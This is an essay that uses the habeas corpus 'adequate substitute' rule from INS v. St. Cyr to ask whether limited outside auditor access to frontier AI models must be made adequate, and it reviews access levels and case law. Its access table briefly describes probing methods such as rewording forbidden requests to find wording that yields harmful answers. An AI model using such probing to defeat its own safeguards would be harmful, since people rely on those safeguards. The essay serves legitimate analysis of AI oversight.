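# Whether restricted outside access to AI models must be replaced by an adequate substitute: the St. Cyr rule as a model

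## Court review of detention and outside review of AI models

Habeas corpus is a court order requiring a jailer to justify a detention, with release if the detention is unlawful. Congress can replace habeas review with another procedure, but this raises constitutional problems if the new procedure is inadequate. In *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), a deportation case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that taking habeas review away without an "adequate substitute" would raise a serious constitutional question.

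AI developers do something that looks a bit similar when they let outsiders test a model but withhold its inner workings and the records of how they built it. The outsiders may get a few weeks of early testing and a summary document instead of full access. It seems reasonable to require that this substitute be adequate, and courts have had to decide what "adequate" means when one kind of check replaces another. Whether their standard carries over to AI depends on how alike the two situations are.

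### Habeas corpus, removal orders and jurisdiction stripping

When a prisoner, or someone acting for the prisoner, files a habeas petition, the official in charge of the jail has to give the court a legal ground for the detention. According to Kim (2009), in *Removing Aliens from the United States*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, courts before American independence used the writ mainly before trial. They used it to make officials follow the required procedures, to ask why someone was in jail when no court had ordered it, and to check that a court which had ordered it had the power to do so. A court hearing a habeas petition decides whether there is a legal basis for holding the prisoner, not whether the prisoner did anything wrong.

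The Suspension Clause of the US Constitution bars suspending the "privilege of the writ" of habeas corpus except when public safety requires it in a rebellion or invasion. The National Constitution Center counts four suspensions: across the country in the Civil War, in eleven South Carolina counties that the Ku Klux Klan had overrun, in two Philippine provinces in 1905, and in Hawaii after Pearl Harbor. The clause's effect at other times is less clear. It might guarantee people habeas review or an adequate substitute, or it might only stop Congress from suspending whatever habeas review the statutes provide.

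Deportation is relevant to court review of detention because the government takes people into custody to deport them. A removal order is the formal decision that a noncitizen must leave the country. It usually comes after a hearing from an immigration judge, who belongs to the executive branch, not the ordinary courts. The person can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals. Once the order is final, the person has 30 days to file a "petition for review" directly with a federal appeals court. Kim recounts that the route into court before 1952 was habeas corpus, and that Congress created the present petition in 1961.

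Jurisdiction stripping is the use of a statute to take away courts' power to hear a class of cases. It is common in immigration law, where Congress has barred or restricted court review of fast-track removals at the border, removals based on certain crimes, refusals of discretionary relief, and decisions to pursue a case. Statutes passed in 1996 also seemed to close off habeas corpus, which was the dispute in *St. Cyr*. Congress responded in 2005 by expressly ending habeas review of many removal orders, but it kept appeals court review of "constitutional claims or questions of law" through the Limited Review Provision, 8 U.S.C. § 1252(a)(2)(D).

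Habeas corpus remained available in immigration cases after that, because a person can challenge the detention separately from the removal order. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, immigration courts decide whether the government may eventually remove someone, and courts hearing habeas petitions decide whether it may detain the person in the meantime. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* puts the number of habeas petitions in recent immigration cases at nearly 50,000. Appeals courts disagree about when detained people can still use the writ, and the question of substitutes is part of that dispute. In a brief for a group of habeas scholars, the Seton Hall Law Center for Social Justice (2026) uses the writ's history to argue what habeas, or any "adequate and effective substitute", must be able to provide.

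### What an AI audit is and who performs one

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who has the weights can copy and alter the model. Developers of "closed" models keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet through an interface called an API.

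*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, after which that party vouches that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. A regulator may commission an audit to find out whether a hiring tool breaks discrimination law, and a customer may commission one to get a second opinion on the developer's safety claims.

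How far an audit should be trusted depends partly on who does it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it doesn't hire. Internal auditors have no real counterpart in habeas corpus, because a court rather than the jailer reviews the detention. From here on, "auditor" means any outside person or body that examines a model or its developer, including those who call themselves evaluators or assessors.

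Few outside organisations evaluate the most advanced AI models. Brundage and colleagues name two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private organisations including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. They use the phrase "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous checking based on deep access to non-public information, and in January 2026 they judged that it did not yet exist. Most evaluators had the same access as the public. Those with more had usually negotiated it under confidential contracts, and they rarely had more than a few weeks to test. In the deepest collaborations Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators also received some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, private assurances from the company, and one staff interview.

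### Four kinds of access

The terms for access come from software testing, where a "black box" is a program whose internal workings the tester can't see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied these terms to AI audits and added "outside-the-box" access for everything that surrounds the model. Brundage and colleagues use the same four kinds of access.

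| Kind of access | What the auditor can use | Something it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the model's outputs | Set the model a series of hacking tasks and score its answers |
| Grey-box | The above, plus some internal information, such as output probabilities | Reword a forbidden request repeatedly, watching which wording makes a harmful answer more likely |
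| White-box | The above, plus the weights, the architecture and the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it handles an input) | Calculate from the model's internals which change to a request will do most to defeat the safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, internal test results, staff | Search the training data for illegal or abusive material |

The first three kinds of access build on one another, but outside-the-box access is separate. An auditor could have the weights without knowing what the developer trained the model on, or read every log without having access to the weights. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets by Abeba Birhane's team and by David Thiel. These audits found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users of the data had overlooked and that would have been hard to find by querying the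 finished model.

Casper and colleagues also illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with a hypothetical auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can chat as a conservative, then as a liberal, and compare the replies. A clear pattern would show pandering, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence against it, because the auditor has tried only a tiny share of the possible conversations. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to predict, from the model's activations alone, which politics the user declared. If the program can't, the model probably doesn't represent that information in a form that could shape its answers. This is better evidence against pandering than transcripts that show none, but it isn't proof, because a weak program might miss information that is there. Casper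 and colleagues themselves describe these methods as imperfect.

The boundaries between the kinds of access are less settled than the table suggests. Auditors use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, to see whether dangerous abilities come back after a developer has suppressed them. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access. Brundage and colleagues also count training data as white-box in their glossary but not in their table of access levels. Because "we gave the auditors white-box access" could describe quite different arrangements, it is worth asking exactly what the auditors could do.

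Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis of the model's internals through an interface but can't copy the weights. They say it would allow every other technique that full white-box access allows, though they consider designing a secure and flexible enough interface an open research problem. The arrangement is important to the comparison with habeas corpus because, if that problem is solved, a developer could withhold the weights while still giving auditors access to the internals.

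More access lets an auditor honestly conclude more. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" and give an invented sample finding for each. At the lowest, after three weeks of API access, the auditor reports no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At the second, after months with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, the auditor has reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. At the third, a multiyear engagement with white-box access to all models, the auditor can report that the company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size. The fourth is meant to hold up even against a company that is trying hard to cheat. They judged that only the lowest level was achievable in January 2026. The levels don't isolate the effect of access, though, because time, money and staff interviews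 increase along with it. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the top two several million dollars a year.

Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum and think that auditors often don't need access to the entire development process. They point out that a black-box result is definitely about the system in question, that the same test works on models of different designs, and that the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. They concede that such audits can't show what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. This leaves them closer to Casper and colleagues than the papers' titles imply, because both papers accept that some questions require more than querying the model, though they disagree about how many.

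### The argument from habeas corpus to AI access

In both settings one party has control of the thing that needs checking, whether a prisoner or a model, and an outsider can check only as much as the rules or the controlling party allow. That likeness suggests an argument:

1. Whoever removes protected review must put an adequate substitute in its place.
2. Outside access to AI models is relevantly like protected review.
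3. Withholding weights or internal access removes it.
4. The lesser access on offer is not equivalent.
5. So the developer, or the law, must supply an adequate substitute.

No court or published work appears to have drawn this parallel, though some works come close. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) study how AI developers resist handing over evidence in lawsuits, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers letting courts rely on technical audits when they review government agencies' use of AI. *Habeas Ex Machina* applies habeas corpus to AI, but to protect people from synthetic profiles that resemble them rather than to address auditors' access.

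Premise 1 is stronger than anything the Court said in *St. Cyr*, where it identified a serious constitutional question but did not answer it. "The St. Cyr rule on removing habeas review" explains how far the rule goes. The two sections after it, "What makes a substitute for habeas adequate" and "Questions of law, questions of fact and the Limited Review Provision", explain what a substitute must do to be adequate.

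Premise 2 looks weakest. The Suspension Clause restrains a government, but most AI developers are private companies that owe auditors only what a contract or statute requires. The section "Whether outside access to AI models is a right that can be taken away" covers this problem and premise 3's assumption that auditors had something that could be taken away. The rest of premise 3 is a factual question, covered in "What developers withhold from auditors and why".

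Premise 4 has a gap, because under the legal test a substitute must be adequate but need not be equivalent. If black-box or grey-box access is already enough for outside review, the developer has supplied the substitute and owes nothing further. "Whether lesser access can do the work of model weights" covers the experiments on this question, and "Three outside assessments of 2026 measured against the adequacy test" covers recent practice.

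Step 5 also leaves open who must provide the substitute. This was easy to answer in *St. Cyr* because Congress had passed the statutes that threatened habeas review and could write the replacement. With AI, a company withholds access, but a legislature might have to provide the substitute. "Other legal tests for replacing evidence or a remedy" covers whether another body of law handles that split better, and "What the comparison supports" gives the conclusion.

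## The St. Cyr rule on removing habeas review

The "adequate substitute" requirement comes from a dispute over whether one man could ask to be excused from deportation. The Court settled the dispute by interpreting statutes rather than ruling on the Constitution, so the case gives only limited support to premise 1, that whoever removes protected review must replace it.

### Enrico St. Cyr's plea and the two 1996 statutes

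Enrico St. Cyr, a citizen of Haiti, became a lawful permanent resident of the United States in 1986. On March 8, 1996, he pleaded guilty in a Connecticut court to selling a controlled substance. The conviction made him deportable, but at that time he could ask the Attorney General to waive deportation under section 212(c) of the immigration statute. This relief was open to permanent residents who had lived lawfully in the country for seven consecutive years. According to the Supreme Court's *INS v. St. Cyr* (2001), officials granted more than 10,000 applications between 1989 and 1995, about half of those they decided.

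Congress then changed the law twice in 1996. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, of April 24, ruled out the waiver for people convicted of a broad set of offences. The Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act, of September 30, repealed the waiver and replaced it with a narrower one that excluded anyone convicted of an "aggravated felony", a category that covers drug trafficking. The government began removal proceedings against St. Cyr in April 1997, after both acts had taken effect. The Attorney General maintained that he no longer had the power to grant St. Cyr a waiver.

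St. Cyr filed a habeas petition arguing that the new restrictions did not apply to people who had pleaded guilty before Congress enacted them. He accepted the facts and that he was deportable. He claimed only that the Attorney General could still legally consider him for the waiver, not that he had a right to it. The Court called this a "pure question of law", which a judge could answer by interpreting the statutes, without finding facts or second-guessing an official's use of discretion. The federal trial court and the appeals court both decided that they could hear the claim, and both agreed with him.

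The government argued that no court could hear St. Cyr's claim, because the second 1996 act provided that "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" removal orders based on certain crimes, including his. If the government was right, the Attorney General's reading of the statute would be final.

Justice Department lawyers Underwood, Schiffer and colleagues conceded in their brief in *Calcano-Martinez v. INS*, a companion case, that some review survived. They accepted that an appeals court could still check whether the person was a noncitizen and whether the conviction was of a kind that triggered the bar, and that it could hear substantial constitutional objections. This didn't help the people in these cases, who disputed none of those things. The appeals court had already suggested that the remaining review did not satisfy the Constitution because it excluded statutory questions like theirs.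 The problem was less the amount of review than its failure to reach the question in dispute. Black-box testing of an AI model, however long, has the same weakness if the auditor's question is about the training data.

### How the Court read the statutes

The Court ruled 5–4 for St. Cyr on June 25, 2001. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, started from a strong presumption that courts can review what government agencies do. He added a clear-statement rule, under which Congress can repeal the courts' habeas jurisdiction only by saying so specifically and unambiguously. Hints in the text or the legislative history aren't enough. Such rules are partly meant to ensure that legislators have faced the issue, as the Court had explained in an earlier case.

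Stevens also relied on constitutional avoidance. Under this doctrine, if one reading of a statute would raise serious constitutional problems and another reading is "fairly possible", a court must adopt the other reading. So he needed to show only that the government's reading raised a serious enough problem and that the statutes allowed another reading, not that the government's reading was unconstitutional.

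The constitutional problem came from the Suspension Clause. Stevens left open whether the clause protects later expansions of habeas corpus, but said that "at the absolute minimum" it protects the writ as it existed in 1789. He described how English and early American courts of that period had used the writ to discharge sailors whom a statute exempted from forced service in the navy, to emancipate slaves, and to free apprentices and inmates of asylums. Foreigners could use it as well as citizens, unless they were enemies. Stevens wrote that courts in these cases corrected errors of law, including mistakes in interpreting or applying statutes, and not only constitutional violations.

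Some of those cases involved private custodians, so courts could use the writ to make a private person justify holding someone. But the difficulty in *St. Cyr* came from the Suspension Clause, which restrains the government.

The government also argued from history. It said that the old writ freed people whom an official had no authority to hold, and that the government clearly had authority to hold St. Cyr, who was deportable. It also said that the writ had never been a way to challenge an official's failure to use his discretion to let someone go. Stevens called these arguments "not insubstantial", but he found substantial evidence that a judge in 1789 could have answered a pure question of law like St. Cyr's.

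He found further support in earlier immigration cases. Before 1952, courts hearing habeas petitions from noncitizens mostly left the facts to officials if some evidence supported the deportation order, but they corrected officials' interpretations of the law. They also let applicants insist on a legally correct ruling about whether they were eligible for a favour, even when officials were free to refuse it. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), for example, the Court had held that a deportable man could challenge the government's failure to exercise discretion that the law gave it.

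Stevens concluded from this that "a serious Suspension Clause issue" would arise if the 1996 acts had taken this power from federal judges and "provided no adequate substitute for its exercise". The opinion therefore uses the phrase "adequate substitute" in a conditional statement explaining why the Court should hesitate before accepting the government's reading.

The government relied on four statutory provisions, one of which was titled "Elimination of Custody Review by Habeas Corpus". Stevens replied that this title, though it looks like the clear statement the Court wanted, couldn't override the text beneath it, which only struck out a 1961 paragraph confirming that deportees in custody could seek habeas review. The text did not change section 2241 of Title 28, the general habeas statute, whose origins go back to 1789. The other three provisions restricted "judicial review" or "jurisdiction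 to review". Stevens argued that in immigration law "judicial review" had historically meant something fuller than habeas corpus, so Congress could restrict it without restricting habeas. None of the four provisions mentioned section 2241, and he concluded that habeas jurisdiction had survived.

He wrote that it "might be permissible" to accept the government's reading if it were clear that another court could answer the legal question, but there was no such court. On the same day, the Supreme Court held in *Calcano-Martinez v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (2001) that appeals courts could not hear these claims on a direct petition for review, though trial courts could still hear them through habeas corpus.

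The Court then answered St. Cyr's question, again by requiring Congress to be clear. Congress had not plainly said that the repeal of the waiver applied to earlier guilty pleas. Defendants give up a trial when they plead guilty, and many noncitizens had probably pleaded guilty partly to keep their chance of a waiver. People in St. Cyr's position therefore remained eligible for a waiver, although the Attorney General could still refuse to grant it.

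### Footnote 38 and how strong the rule is

Congress later took up a suggestion that Stevens made in footnote 38. Responding to a complaint that the ruling would give convicted noncitizens more court review than other noncitizens, he wrote that Congress could "provide an adequate substitute through the courts of appeals" without raising any constitutional question. He cited *Swain v. Pressley* (1977), a decision about a substitute for habeas corpus. No such substitute was before the Court, so the footnote is advice about a possible future statute rather than a ruling.

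The Court held that federal trial courts still had the power to hear St. Cyr's petition. It did not decide whether Congress had violated the Suspension Clause, or would have violated it by writing the same restrictions more clearly. Stevens gave the difficulty of working out what the clause protects as a reason not to answer that question. Justice Stephen Breyer described the decision the same way for the Court in *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), writing that the Court had avoided serious constitutional questions in *St. Cyr* by reading the 1996 provisions as permitting habeas review.

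Saying that *St. Cyr* requires a substitute therefore overstates its holding. If Congress had named section 2241, abolished habeas review for people like St. Cyr and provided no substitute, the Court would have had to decide whether the Constitution allowed this. The opinion strongly suggests that the majority was worried about the answer, but the Court did not decide the question. Kim blurs this distinction by referring to a "constitutional requirement" that some adequate substitute be available for all removal orders. By the time Kim wrote, the Court had ruled on the constitutional question for a different group of prisoners in *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), which is better authority for that phrase than *St. Cyr*.

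Premise 1 needs weakening if it is to rest on *St. Cyr* alone. The case supports roughly the claim that a legislature must say so expressly if it wants to remove habeas review, and that if it also provides no adequate substitute, there is serious doubt whether it may remove that review at all. The requirement to speak clearly is probably the easier part to apply to AI. Suppose a contract gives an auditor access to a model's internal activations, and a later, vaguer clause about confidentiality seems to withdraw it. Someone applying *St. Cyr*'s approach to the contract would presume that the access continues until the developer plainly says otherwise. A developer willing to say so could still withdraw the access, but the withdrawal would be visible.

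### Justice Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statutes were unambiguous. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas joined his whole dissent, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined most of it. Scalia argued that the majority had invented a "magic words" requirement, under which Congress had to name habeas corpus or section 2241 even when its meaning was obvious. He pointed out that other clear-statement rules require only that the meaning be plain to a reader. He also thought constitutional avoidance had no role in the case, because it is a way of choosing between possible readings and the statutes had only one.

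His best textual evidence was another part of the same 1996 act, which made "judicial review" of certain fast-track removals available "in habeas corpus proceedings". This is hard to reconcile with the view that Congress used "judicial review" to mean something separate from habeas corpus. He also quoted the 1961 paragraph, including the word "judicial", which Stevens had left out when quoting it. The paragraph allowed people in custody to "obtain judicial review thereof by habeas corpus proceedings".

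Stevens answered that the fast-track provision didn't show that Congress had meant to abandon a long-standing distinction between two legal terms. He said it at most made the statute more ambiguous, which didn't help the government because removing habeas review required the clearest statement. His answer is consistent, but it depends almost entirely on how demanding the clear-statement rule is. Scalia's interpretation seems to me closer to the ordinary meaning of the words.

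Scalia also criticised the practical result. Convicted noncitizens could now go to a trial court, with no fixed deadline, and then to an appeals court, while other noncitizens had to go straight to an appeals court within 30 days. Congress had set out to speed up the removal of people with convictions, but the majority's reading gave them an extra layer of review. In footnote 38, which was part of the reply, Stevens said that habeas review was considerably narrower than ordinary review of agency decisions, and that Congress was free to send everyone to the appeals courts. Scalia conceded that habeas review was narrower but said this made no difference in the many cases about questions of law.

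Scalia's constitutional argument was that the Suspension Clause does not guarantee habeas corpus at all. Dictionaries of the period defined "suspend" as stopping something for a time. Founding-era legislatures had suspended the writ in this sense, as Massachusetts did for seven months during Shays's Rebellion. Scalia took the clause to be aimed at that abuse, not at permanent changes to the scope of the writ. He noted that four state ratifying conventions had objected to the Constitution because it did not affirmatively guarantee habeas corpus. He also relied on Chief Justice John Marshall's statement in *Ex parte Bollman* (1807) that the power to award the writ "must be given by written law".

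The majority found it implausible that the framers would have forbidden a temporary suspension while allowing a permanent one. Stevens read Marshall as saying the clause was meant to keep the privilege from being lost through either action or inaction by Congress. Scalia fairly responded that the majority accepted that Congress had to provide for the writ by statute before it could be suspended. If Congress was free not to create habeas jurisdiction, it is not obvious why it could never take it away again.

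The disagreement matters for any argument built on *St. Cyr*, because if Scalia was right about the clause, it did not require Congress to provide a substitute. O'Connor did not join this part of his dissent. She was willing to assume that the clause guarantees some minimum of habeas review, and agreed with Scalia only that St. Cyr's claim fell outside it. Much of the historical argument depends on how one describes that claim. Scalia described it as an attempt to make an official exercise discretion, and could find no court that had granted habeas relief of this kind before *Accardi* in 1954. The majority described it as a question about whether St. Cyr was eligible to be considered.

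Scalia also argued that if removing any form of habeas review that had ever existed counted as a suspension, the clause would be a "one-way ratchet." Congress could add review but never take it back, which he thought absurd. The majority avoided this problem by treating the review available in 1789 as the minimum. An equivalent rule for AI audits would need a baseline too, and it is much less clear what that would be. If every privilege a developer once gave an auditor became permanent, developers would have a good reason to give less in the first place.

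### The REAL ID Act of 2005

Congress responded four years later with the REAL ID Act, which is better known for its rules on driving licences. The House had passed a version of it, and negotiators from the two chambers put it into an emergency spending bill for defence and tsunami relief. The Senate's version of the spending bill had not contained the REAL ID provisions, according to *Immigration*, the Congressional Research Service's analysis of the act. The House passed the combined bill by 368 to 58 (Voteview, *109th Congress > House > Vote 160*, 2005) and the Senate by 100 to 0 (Voteview, *109th Congress > Senate > Vote 117*, 2005). It became law on May 11, 2005. These margins are weak evidence of members' views on habeas corpus, because voting against the bill also meant voting against money for the armed forces.

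In the conference report, which explains the negotiated text, Congress set out its objections to *St. Cyr*. The biggest was that people with criminal convictions could now delay their removal for years. The report repeated Scalia's point that they got two rounds of review while others got one. It also said that the decision had split issues between the trial courts and the appeals courts, and that the appeals courts disagreed about where constitutional challenges belonged. Finally, it said that Congress had been trying to end this kind of habeas review in 1996. That fits Scalia's reading, but one Congress's account of what another intended nine years earlier is fairly weak evidence.

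Section 106 of the act added the words the majority had found missing. The provisions now in the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of orders of removal* bar review "notwithstanding" other laws, "including section 2241 of title 28, or any other habeas corpus provision". With a few exceptions, a petition to an appeals court became the only way to challenge a removal order in court. The 30-day deadline applied to everyone, and trial courts had to transfer their pending habeas cases.

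However, Congress did not simply return to the system the government had defended in 2001, because the Limited Review Provision would have let St. Cyr take his own question to an appeals court despite his conviction. Underwood and colleagues had argued for the government that if the Constitution did require some review, it should take place in the appeals courts. The appeals court in those cases had remarked that its judges might also choose such a system if they were legislators.

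The conference report presented the change as modest, stating that section 106 "simply restores such review to its former settled forum prior to 1996". It quoted footnote 38, with emphasis on the words "adequate substitute", and described review in the appeals courts as an "adequate and effective" alternative to habeas corpus. *St. Cyr* provided little basis for checking Congress's assessment of its own work, because the Court had said that a substitute could be adequate but had not explained, beyond the reference to *Swain*, what would make it so.

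## What makes a substitute for habeas adequate

Before *St. Cyr*, the Supreme Court had upheld two statutes that moved prisoners' challenges from one court to another, and the prisoners lost little. In 2008, the Court examined for the first time a substitute that sharply reduced review, and most of the law on adequacy comes from that decision.

### Moving review to another court: *Hayman* and *Swain*

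Until 1948, a federal prisoner who wanted to challenge his conviction through habeas corpus had to file in the district where he was imprisoned, often far from the witnesses and trial records. The Supreme Court reported in *United States v. Hayman* (1952) that petitions rose from about 310 a year in 1936 and 1937 to 845 a year in 1943 to 1945, while the number of prisoners who won release rose only from 22 a year to 26. It also reported that five of the 84 trial districts, which had large prisons such as Alcatraz and Leavenworth, received 63% of the petitions from federal prisoners.

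Congress responded with section 2255 of Title 28, which required federal prisoners to file a motion with the court that sentenced them. They could still use habeas corpus if the motion was "inadequate or ineffective to test the legality of [their] detention". Lawyers call this exception a saving clause.

Hayman was serving twenty years for forging government cheques and related crimes. He said his lawyer had also represented Juanita Jackson, a principal witness against him, without his knowledge. The sentencing court took evidence on this for three days without notifying Hayman or bringing him to court, then found that he had known and agreed. The appeals court thought section 2255 permitted this one-sided inquiry and so could not replace habeas corpus.

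The Supreme Court agreed that the inquiry was improper, as the government had conceded, but attributed the error to the trial court rather than the statute. Section 2255 required a hearing, and Hayman had to be there because the dispute was about what he had known. The Court found that Congress had meant to give prisoners "the same rights in another and more convenient forum". It did not reach the constitutional question, because the saving clause kept habeas corpus available if the motion proved inadequate or ineffective.

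In 1970 Congress gave the District of Columbia a new local court system and copied section 2255 into the District's code. Pressley, a prisoner sentenced for larceny by the new Superior Court, filed for habeas corpus in the federal trial court anyway. He argued that a substitute had to be "exactly commensurate" with habeas corpus, and that this one was not because Superior Court judges lacked the life tenure and salary protection of federal judges.

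The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Swain v. Pressley* (1977). Stevens, writing for six justices, said a substitute does not suspend the writ if it is "neither inadequate nor ineffective to test the legality of a person's detention". The Superior Court's remedy matched habeas corpus in every respect except the judges' tenure. The Constitution already allowed judges without life tenure to conduct criminal trials, so Stevens presumed they could also decide the constitutional questions that such trials raise. If the remedy proved inadequate, the saving clause would let the prisoner return to the federal court.

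*Swain v. Pressley* therefore supports the distinction between an adequate substitute and an equivalent one, on which premise 4 of the argument about AI access depends. A substitute can differ from habeas corpus in a way the Court takes seriously and still be adequate. But the Court's formula, "neither inadequate nor ineffective," mostly restates the question. Chief Justice Warren Burger and two colleagues would have avoided the formula. Burger's concurrence interpreted the Suspension Clause by what the writ meant when the framers wrote the clause, and concluded that Pressley's claim fell outside it.

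### What the Guantánamo procedure lacked

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States held foreigners at its naval station in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, as "enemy combatants". The Defense Department set up Combatant Status Review Tribunals to decide whether each man was one. The Detainee Treatment Act of 2005 let detainees appeal the tribunals' decisions to the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2006 Congress took away the courts' power to hear their habeas petitions. Lakhdar Boumediene and other detainees, who denied belonging to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, challenged the 2006 statute.

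The Guantánamo detainees won 5–4 in the Supreme Court's *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008). Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, held that the Suspension Clause applied at Guantánamo. The government did not claim that Congress had formally suspended the writ, so the 2006 statute was constitutional only if the appeal still open to detainees was an adequate substitute for habeas.

Kennedy found little guidance in *Hayman* and *Swain*. Congress had passed the statutes in those cases to make review more efficient. They gave courts broad powers to find facts and set judgments aside, and their saving clauses kept habeas corpus available as a last resort. Congress passed the Guantánamo statutes to restrict review and included no saving clause.

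Kennedy declined to list everything an adequate substitute needs, but he named two features he thought uncontroversial. The prisoner must have a meaningful opportunity to show that the detention rests on "the erroneous application or interpretation" of the law, a phrase he took from *St. Cyr*. The court must also have the power to order release, although release won't be the right remedy in every case.

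Beyond that minimum, the amount of review required depends on the earlier proceedings. A person convicted by a criminal court has normally had a fair hearing before a judge with no stake in the result, so a later court can accept most of the factual findings. A court has much less reason to defer when an official ordered the detention. Kennedy therefore considered the tribunal and the appeal together, as "the sum total of procedural protections".

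The tribunals gave detainees few procedural protections. A detainee had no lawyer, only a "personal representative" who was not his advocate. He could see only the unclassified part of the government's evidence, so he might not know the most serious allegation against him. He could question any witness who testified, but the tribunal could accept almost any hearsay, so this right was "more theoretical than real". The tribunal also presumed that the government's evidence was sound unless he rebutted it. Kennedy thought that even a tribunal acting in good faith would run a considerable risk of getting the facts wrong, and a mistake could keep a man in custody for a generation. The reviewing court therefore needed authority to assess the government's evidence and to consider new evidence in the detainee's favour.

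Kennedy then checked whether the appeal supplied these powers, and he resolved most doubts in the government's favor. The 2005 act did not mention release, but he was willing to assume it implied a power to order release. The act let the appeals court decide only whether the tribunal had followed the Defense Department's standards and procedures, and whether those were lawful. He accepted that this might still cover most of the detainees' legal arguments, including their claim that the President had no authority to hold them indefinitely. He also assumed the appeals court could correct factual findings and consider helpful evidence that the government could reasonably have obtained at the time of the tribunal.

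However, he could find no way to read the act to allow evidence that became available only later. One detainee, Mohamed Nechla, had asked his tribunal to contact his employer, who he said would confirm that he had no link to al-Qaeda. The tribunal agreed that this testimony would be relevant but found that the employer was not reasonably available. Nechla's lawyer now said the employer was available, but the appeals court could not have heard the testimony.

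The government replied that a detainee with new evidence could ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to convene another tribunal. Kennedy rejected this as a replacement for court review, because the decision was entirely the Deputy Secretary's and no court could review a refusal. He added that the act might have been inadequate even if it had let the court consider new evidence. Reading all the missing powers into it would have come close to recreating the habeas review that Congress had tried to abolish.

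Delay also counted against the government. Some of the men had been in custody for six years, and the first appeals under the 2005 act, filed more than a year earlier, had not led to a decision on the merits. The Court therefore let them go straight to habeas. Kennedy did allow for the government's practical concerns. The need for secrecy did not justify withholding review, but he expected the trial court to protect intelligence sources and methods as far as possible. He also suggested sending all the cases to a single court.

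Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting for four justices, called the system "the most generous set of procedural protections ever afforded" to foreigners the country had detained as enemy combatants. He thought the Court should first have determined what rights the detainees had and then asked whether the system protected them. Instead, he said, the Court had compared an undefined appeal with "an equally undefined habeas right". None of the men before the Court had tried the appeal, so nobody knew how well it would work. Justice David Souter answered in a concurrence that complaints about haste were unconvincing after six years of detention.

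Roberts had a point about the missing baseline, because Kennedy left the trial courts to decide much of what habeas corpus would give these detainees. But if Kennedy read the act correctly, the appeals court had no power to consider new evidence, and waiting to see how the appeal worked in practice would not have changed that.

The majority was also unclear about who had to prove what. Kennedy wrote that the detainees had met their burden of showing that the appeal was inadequate, but in the next paragraph he wrote that the government's failure to show it was adequate was enough. The ambiguity did not affect the outcome because the statute had such an obvious gap, but it could decide a closer case.

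### How appeals courts judged the 2005 immigration scheme

The federal appeals courts found it easier to uphold the REAL ID Act, which replaced habeas review of removal orders with a petition for review. Most compared what the two procedures covered. In *Alexandre v. U.S. Attorney General* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that habeas had let people in immigration cases raise legal questions, but not factual or discretionary ones. The petition for review covered the same legal questions, so the court held that it was adequate. The Third, Eighth and Ninth Circuits also upheld the scheme.

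A substitute that covers the same questions as habeas does not help someone who misses its 30-day deadline, which had not applied to habeas petitions. Nancy Morawetz (2006), in *Back to Back to the Future*, pointed out that before 1996 people generally had 90 days to seek review, with habeas as a backstop for unusual cases. She warned that the 2005 act, whose review provisions Congress had passed without hearings, might create new problems of "adequate access to the courts".

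In the Second Circuit's *Ruiz-Martinez v. Mukasey* (2008), three men who had missed the 30-day deadline argued that the petition was not an adequate substitute because 30 days was too short for people who might be in detention and might not speak English. The court held that the petition was adequate. It noted that it had upheld a one-year limit for prisoners challenging criminal convictions because that limit gave them "some reasonable opportunity" to be heard. It admitted that it had never decided how short a limit could be, and it did not directly answer the argument about language and detention.

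The court was more receptive to a narrower complaint, about people whose 30 days to file had already run out when the act took effect on May 11, 2005. For them, the act replaced habeas corpus with a procedure they could no longer use. The Third Circuit had dealt with this problem in Kolkevich's 2007 case, where the filing period began on March 21, 2005. It reasoned that his earlier chance to file for habeas corpus did not show that he had an adequate substitute afterwards. Both courts gave people in this position 30 days from the date of the act to file.

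This helped only one of the three men before the Second Circuit. Jose Luis Ruiz-Martinez had filed two days after the act became law, so the court heard his case, though he lost. Flynn Williamson's petition was dated early May, but the court's stamp showed it arrived in July, after the deadline. Elias Seoud, who was in prison and had no lawyer, filed in July 2006 to challenge a June 1 order and also missed the deadline. The court held that the deadline was jurisdictional, meaning judges had no power to excuse lateness.

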